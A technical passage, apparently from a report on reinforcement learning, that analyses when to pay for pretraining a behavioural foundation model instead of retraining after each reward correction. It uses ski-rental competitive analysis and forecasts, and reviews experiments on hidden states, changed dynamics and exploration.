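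Even occasional failures matter when a warm start needs little training. Suppose the designer notices each failure and then trains from scratch, so both attempts count toward the total training. The table gives the resulting count of reward corrections for the worked example.

| Share of warm starts that fail | Warm start takes half a run | Warm start takes a tenth of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.8 | 211 |
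| 10% | 32.2 | 100 |
| 20% | 27.6 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 19.2 | 32.2 |

If one in ten warm starts fails, the count for the ones that need the least training falls by more than half. A designer who expects c_f to be 0.1 should therefore measure it over several corrections, including those where the warm start fails, before deciding that pretraining would need hundreds of corrections to be worthwhile.

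## When should one pay for pretraining if future revisions are unknown?

A designer can use the break-even count to choose only if they know how many revisions are coming. Computer scientists study this kind of decision as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis every day or buy a pair once, without knowing how many more days they will ski. Retraining corresponds to renting and pretraining to buying.

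In the running example, the first policy has misbehaved, so one revision is already due. Retraining takes 1 unit and pretraining takes 20. Suppose for now that a zero-shot policy takes 0 units and is as good as a trained one. If N revisions turn out to be needed, including the one due, the best total in hindsight is the smaller of N and 20.

### A rule that needs no forecast

The designer can retrain for each of the first 19 revisions and pretrain when the 20th arrives. If fewer than 20 arrive, this is the best choice in hindsight. If 20 or more arrive, the total is 19 + 20 = 39, when 20 would have been enough. The total is therefore at most 39/20, or 1.95, times the best total in hindsight.

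No fixed rule has a better guarantee than pretraining at the 20th revision. If the designer pretrains at revision t, the worst case is that the revisions stop there. The designer has then done the equivalent of t − 1 + 20 single-reward runs, when the smaller of t and 20 would have been enough. For t below 20, the ratio is 1 + 19/t, which is 2.9 at the 10th revision. For t above 20, it is (t + 19)/20, which is at least 2. The lecture notes *Competitive Analysis* derive the general guarantee, 2 − 1/s, for a purchase that costs as much as s rentals. The conservative forward-backward model took as long to pretrain as three single-reward runs, so a designer using it would retrain twice, then pretrain, and spend at most 1.67 times the shortest possible training time.

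Choosing the moment at random gives a better guarantee on average. In *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems*, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues studied a computer process that is waiting for a lock and can either keep checking, at a running cost, or go to sleep, at a fixed cost. They proved that drawing the switching time at random, with the right probabilities, keeps the expected cost within e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the lowest possible in hindsight, and that no other random rule can guarantee less. With a price of 20, the designer would draw one of the first 20 revisions, with probabilities rising from 2.9% for the 1st to 7.8% for the 20th. The designer would then pay for pretraining at the 12th revision on average, and the expected total cost would be at most 1.56 times the lowest possible.

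After an unlucky draw, a designer can pretrain at the first revision and never need another, using 20 times the resources that retraining would have taken. The random guarantee also assumes that the number of revisions doesn't depend on the draw. Karlin and colleagues note that the limit returns to 2 if later events can depend on the choice. The dependence is harmful if revisions tend to stop soon after pretraining, perhaps because quick feedback helps the designer get the reward right.

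### Where pretraining differs from buying skis

If each zero-shot policy loses return worth 0.4 of a training run and takes 0.01 of a run to fit, pretraining saves only 0.59 of a run per revision. The best fixed rule is then to retrain 33 times before pretraining. Its guarantee improves to 1.57 because even the best choice in hindsight incurs these losses.

The world model in the earlier illustration is an option between renting and buying, as it took 5 units to train and half a unit for each policy. A designer who knew the number of revisions in advance would retrain for up to 10, use the world model for up to 30, and use the behavioural foundation model for more. Lotker (2008) calls this kind of choice multislope ski rental and gives a randomized strategy for it. For any set of options, the strategy's expected cost is at most e (about 2.72) times that of the best choice made with hindsight.

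Retraining can also reduce the amount of new data that later pretraining needs, because the transitions it collects can be reused. If each run's data reduces this requirement by 0.25 units, pretraining at the 20th revision takes 15.25 units and the guarantee improves from 1.95 to 1.71. This saving is uncertain because data from earlier retraining may be too narrow.

The rule also depends on whether the designer wants to minimize compute or waiting time. In the earlier example, pretraining on eight machines took only 2.5 times as long as one ordinary run. The designer should therefore retrain only once before pretraining if waiting time matters most, but 19 times if compute does. With spare machines, pretraining can run while retraining continues, so it uses compute but causes no delay.

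### Buying at once or never

A designer who can forecast N may do better than the 19-run rule. Suppose that each revision is followed by another with constant probability q. The chance of at least one more is q, the chance of at least two more is q², and so on, so the expected number still to come is

q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q).

If each revision is followed by another with probability q, the expected number of revisions, including the one already due, is 1/(1 − q). Suppose pretraining would break even after 20 revisions. With q = 0.9, the designer expects 10 revisions and should never pretrain. With q = 0.96, the designer expects 25 and should pretrain at once. At q = 0.95, the designer expects 20, so the two choices are equally good.

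This designer learns nothing by waiting, because the expected number of revisions still to come is the same after ten revisions as after one. If pretraining is worthwhile at the 11th revision, it was just as worthwhile at the first, and the designer has wasted ten training runs. The average of 3.1 revisions in the grid experiment corresponds to a q of about 0.76. That is too low to justify pretraining equivalent to 20 training runs, but high enough if pretraining is equivalent to 3, as in the conservative model.

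*Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2026) shows that the same advice holds for every log-concave forecast, one where the ratio of each probability to the one before it never rises. Bell-shaped forecasts and forecasts where every number of revisions up to some limit is equally likely both have this property. If every number from 1 to 50 is equally likely, the expected number is 25.5 and the designer should pretrain at once. If the limit is 30, the expected number is 15.5 and the designer should never pretrain.

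This advice minimises expected cost, but Fujiwara and Iwama, in *Average-Case Competitive Analyses for Ski-Rental Problems*, minimise the average ratio of the actual cost to the lowest cost possible in hindsight. With a constant chance of continuing, a mean of 40 revisions and a pretraining price of 20, their rule is to retrain between 8 and 10 times and then pretrain. The ratio puts a lot of weight on a wasted purchase in a short project, even though it wastes at most 20 units. A company paying for many projects from one budget should probably minimise expected cost.

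### When each revision is informative

In practice, q is usually unknown, but each revision is evidence about it. Suppose half of all projects are easy, with q = 0.5, and half are hard, with q = 0.98, and the designer can't tell at first which kind this one is. If a sixth revision is needed, the probability that the project is hard rises from 50% to 97%.

To find the best moment to buy, the designer can calculate the expected cost of each possible moment, as Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, do. For pretraining at revision t, it is

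f(t) = Σ d · P(N = d), summed over d < t, plus (t − 1 + 20) · P(N ≥ t).

| Pretrain at | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 1st revision | 20.0 |
| 2nd | 15.8 |
| 4th | 13.0 |
| 6th | 12.7 |
| 10th | 13.5 |
| 20th | 15.8 |
| Never | 26.0 |

Retraining five times before pretraining reduces the expected total by more than a third compared with pretraining immediately. Most easy projects end within those five revisions, so the designer rarely pretrains a model for one of them.

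Kim and Fan give a smaller example in which skiing lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days otherwise, and buying skis costs as much as renting them for three days. Buying at once costs 3 days' rent and never buying costs 1.8 on average, but renting for one day and then buying if skiing continues costs 1.6 on average.

Kang and colleagues propose a simpler general rule, which is to buy as soon as the expected cost of renting from now on reaches the purchase price. This rule does not minimise expected cost for every forecast, although they state that it does. In the example of easy and hard projects, the designer expects 26 revisions at the start, so the rule recommends pretraining at once, at a cost of 20 units instead of 12.7. The rule compares buying now only with renting for ever, not with renting once more and then deciding.

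The content of past revisions may be as informative as their number. If each correction changes the same weight by less than the one before, the designer is probably close to finishing. If every new policy reveals a different kind of fault, many more revisions are likely.

### Forecasts that may be wrong

A designer can use a forecast without trusting it completely. Kim and Fan keep the purchase date between λb and b/λ, where b is the price and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With b = 20 and λ = 0.5, the designer pretrains no earlier than the 10th revision and no later than the 40th, whatever the forecast. The total is then at most 2.95 times the best in hindsight. This guarantee is weaker than 1.95, but it lets the designer benefit from a good forecast.

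Cui and Dinitz (2026), in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, find the best time to buy under the forecast and then wait about √b revisions longer, where b is the purchase price. At a price of 20, the delay is four or five revisions. It protects against forecasts that are slightly wrong. If a designer expects short projects to end after five revisions and plans to pretrain at the sixth, a short project that needs six would lead to a wasted purchase. With the delay, the expected loss from a wrong forecast is at most of the order of √b times the forecast's error, which is the average number of revisions by which the forecast has to shift to match the truth. A further safeguard limits the loss to the order of b log b, however bad the forecast is. Both bounds leave out constants, so the delay of four or five revisions is only a rough guide.

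A company with several robots could base its forecast on earlier projects, and even one helps somewhat. Karlin and colleagues analyze a buyer who looks only at the previous case, buying at once if it lasted longer than the break-even point and otherwise waiting until that point to buy. They prove that this buyer pays at most about three times the best total over a long series.

### Paying for pretraining more than once

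Skis last for the whole problem, but a pretrained model may not. Suppose that a fraction p of revisions need a new model. Over many revisions, pretraining then costs c_z + p·C_pre per revision on average, and retraining costs c_f. Pretraining pays in the long run only if

p < (c_f − c_z) / C_pre.

In the running example the limit is 0.99/20 = 0.0495, or about one revision in twenty.

| Share of revisions that need a new model | Average cost per revision, after the first purchase | N* if the first policy already exists |
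|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 20.2 |
| 1% | 0.21 | 25.3 |
| 2% | 0.41 | 33.9 |
| 4% | 0.81 | 105 |
| 5% | 1.01 | never |

Models that take less time to pretrain can tolerate more failures. With the measured training times, the highest tolerable failure rate is one revision in three for the conservative forward-backward model, one in five for BREEZE after a million updates, and one in ten for BREEZE in its heaviest setting. This limit also falls when retraining takes less time. If a warm start reduces c_f to 0.1 in the running example, even one failure in 200 revisions is too many.

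For now, it is reasonable to count a full pretraining run for each new model, because Jeen concluded from the failed fine-tuning experiments that training a new model currently works better than updating an old one on new data.

*Primal-Dual Online Algorithms for the Parking Permit Problem* (2026) studies permits that each last for a fixed time. Ski rental is the special case with two permits, the more expensive of which never expires. A pretrained model has no fixed expiry date, but the 19-run rule still works if the designer can recognise each change that would make a model outdated and restart the count there. No model remains useful after such a change, so the best total in hindsight is the sum of the best totals for the periods between changes. The guarantee of 1.95 holds in each period and therefore overall.

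### Corrections that need a new model

Four kinds of correction can make a pretrained model outdated.

- The reward may depend on something the model never observed. If people complain that the parcel robot is noisy and it has no microphone, no labelling of its stored states can express the complaint.
- The correction may concern states that are missing from the data, such as icy pavements in logs from the summer.
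- The reward may depend on history. A penalty for passing the same person twice is impossible to calculate from the current positions alone.
- The correction may arrive together with changed dynamics, for example when the company fits a heavier battery and revises the braking penalty at the same time.

The designer can sometimes keep the data and replace only the model. If the logs identify people, a program can work out whom the robot has already passed and add that to each state. The designer can also keep the data if it contains the relevant variable but the model's features don't represent it.

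Training one ordinary policy for an awkward correction is only a temporary fix, because corrections accumulate. Once the reward includes a noise penalty, every later version will probably include it too. The old pretrained model won't work for any of them, so the designer has to pretrain again or go back to retraining for each correction.

Changed dynamics also make retraining harder. Old transitions no longer show what will happen, so relabelling them is less useful, and the earlier policy may be a poor starting point. If c_f is higher for these revisions, the designer should include the higher values in the average c_f used to calculate the limit on p.

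### Experiments with hidden states and changed dynamics

In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) tested what happens when a model receives only part of the state. Poor observations can make the forward network mispredict where a policy leads, or make the backward network turn the reward labels into the wrong task vector. On three simulated bodies, they either added noise to the observations or blanked out 20% of them at random. In five of the six combinations, an ordinary forward-backward model scored less than half as much as one given the full state.

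Giving the networks a memory of the last 32 steps helped, and on the four-legged robot it nearly restored the full score. This could keep a model useful when a reward depends on recent history. However, the designer has to include the memory before pretraining, and in Jeen's thesis it made pretraining take about three times as long. Memory can also recover a hidden variable only if earlier observations contain some trace of it, so it would not help a robot without a microphone detect sound.

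Jeen and colleagues also changed the dynamics. They pretrained models on bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then tested them at the normal values and at twice the normal values. At the normal values, which lie between the training values, the ordinary model matched a model trained on the normal body in two of the three cases. At twice the normal values, it did worse in all three. The model with memory did about as well as the other methods or better throughout.

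*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) explains why simply mixing data from different environments can fail. If a door is on the left in some layouts and on the right in others, a forward-backward model averages the future visits from both, and the resulting policy may suit neither. The paper's remedy, Rotation-FB, infers the dynamics from a short trajectory without rewards and keeps the task vectors for different dynamics apart during training. The table gives scores under dynamics in the training data, then under new ones.

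| Method | Point in a maze | Ant in wind | Robot arm with varying friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| Forward-backward, told which environment it is in | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

Labelling each training environment worked very well on familiar dynamics but failed almost completely on new ones. Rotation-FB lost 14% of its score with the ant and 38% in the maze. A designer who expects hardware changes could therefore pretrain on many variations and avoid some later pretraining runs, but would have to accept a larger performance gap after a change. In the maze and room tests, the benefit of adding training layouts levelled off at about 25. The inference step also needs a trajectory from the changed environment, about 100 steps long in these tests, so c_z is no longer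 zero in environment steps.

### Rewards that appear only when the agent acts

Sometimes the designer can't label stored states because the reward depends on customers' reactions or on prices that nobody knows in advance. The agent then has to act to find out what earns a reward. This raises c_z but doesn't necessarily require a new model.

*Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the pretrained model to explore. At each step, the algorithm estimates the task vector from the rewards so far, then chooses a vector whose policy has a high predicted return or would visit features it has little information about. In a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps, whereas labelling every state would have taken 81 labels.

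A result from such a small grid is weak evidence about robots, although Rupf and colleagues' related method needed about 5,000 steps with more complicated simulated bodies. If an ordinary training run takes a million steps, 5,000 steps add only 0.005 to c_z and hardly change the break-even count. Like ordinary regression, Bagot and colleagues' method can't work if the features don't encode the reward.

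Exploration can also be harmful outside a simulator. For example, the parcel robot would have to pass close to some pedestrians to learn how strongly they object to close passes.
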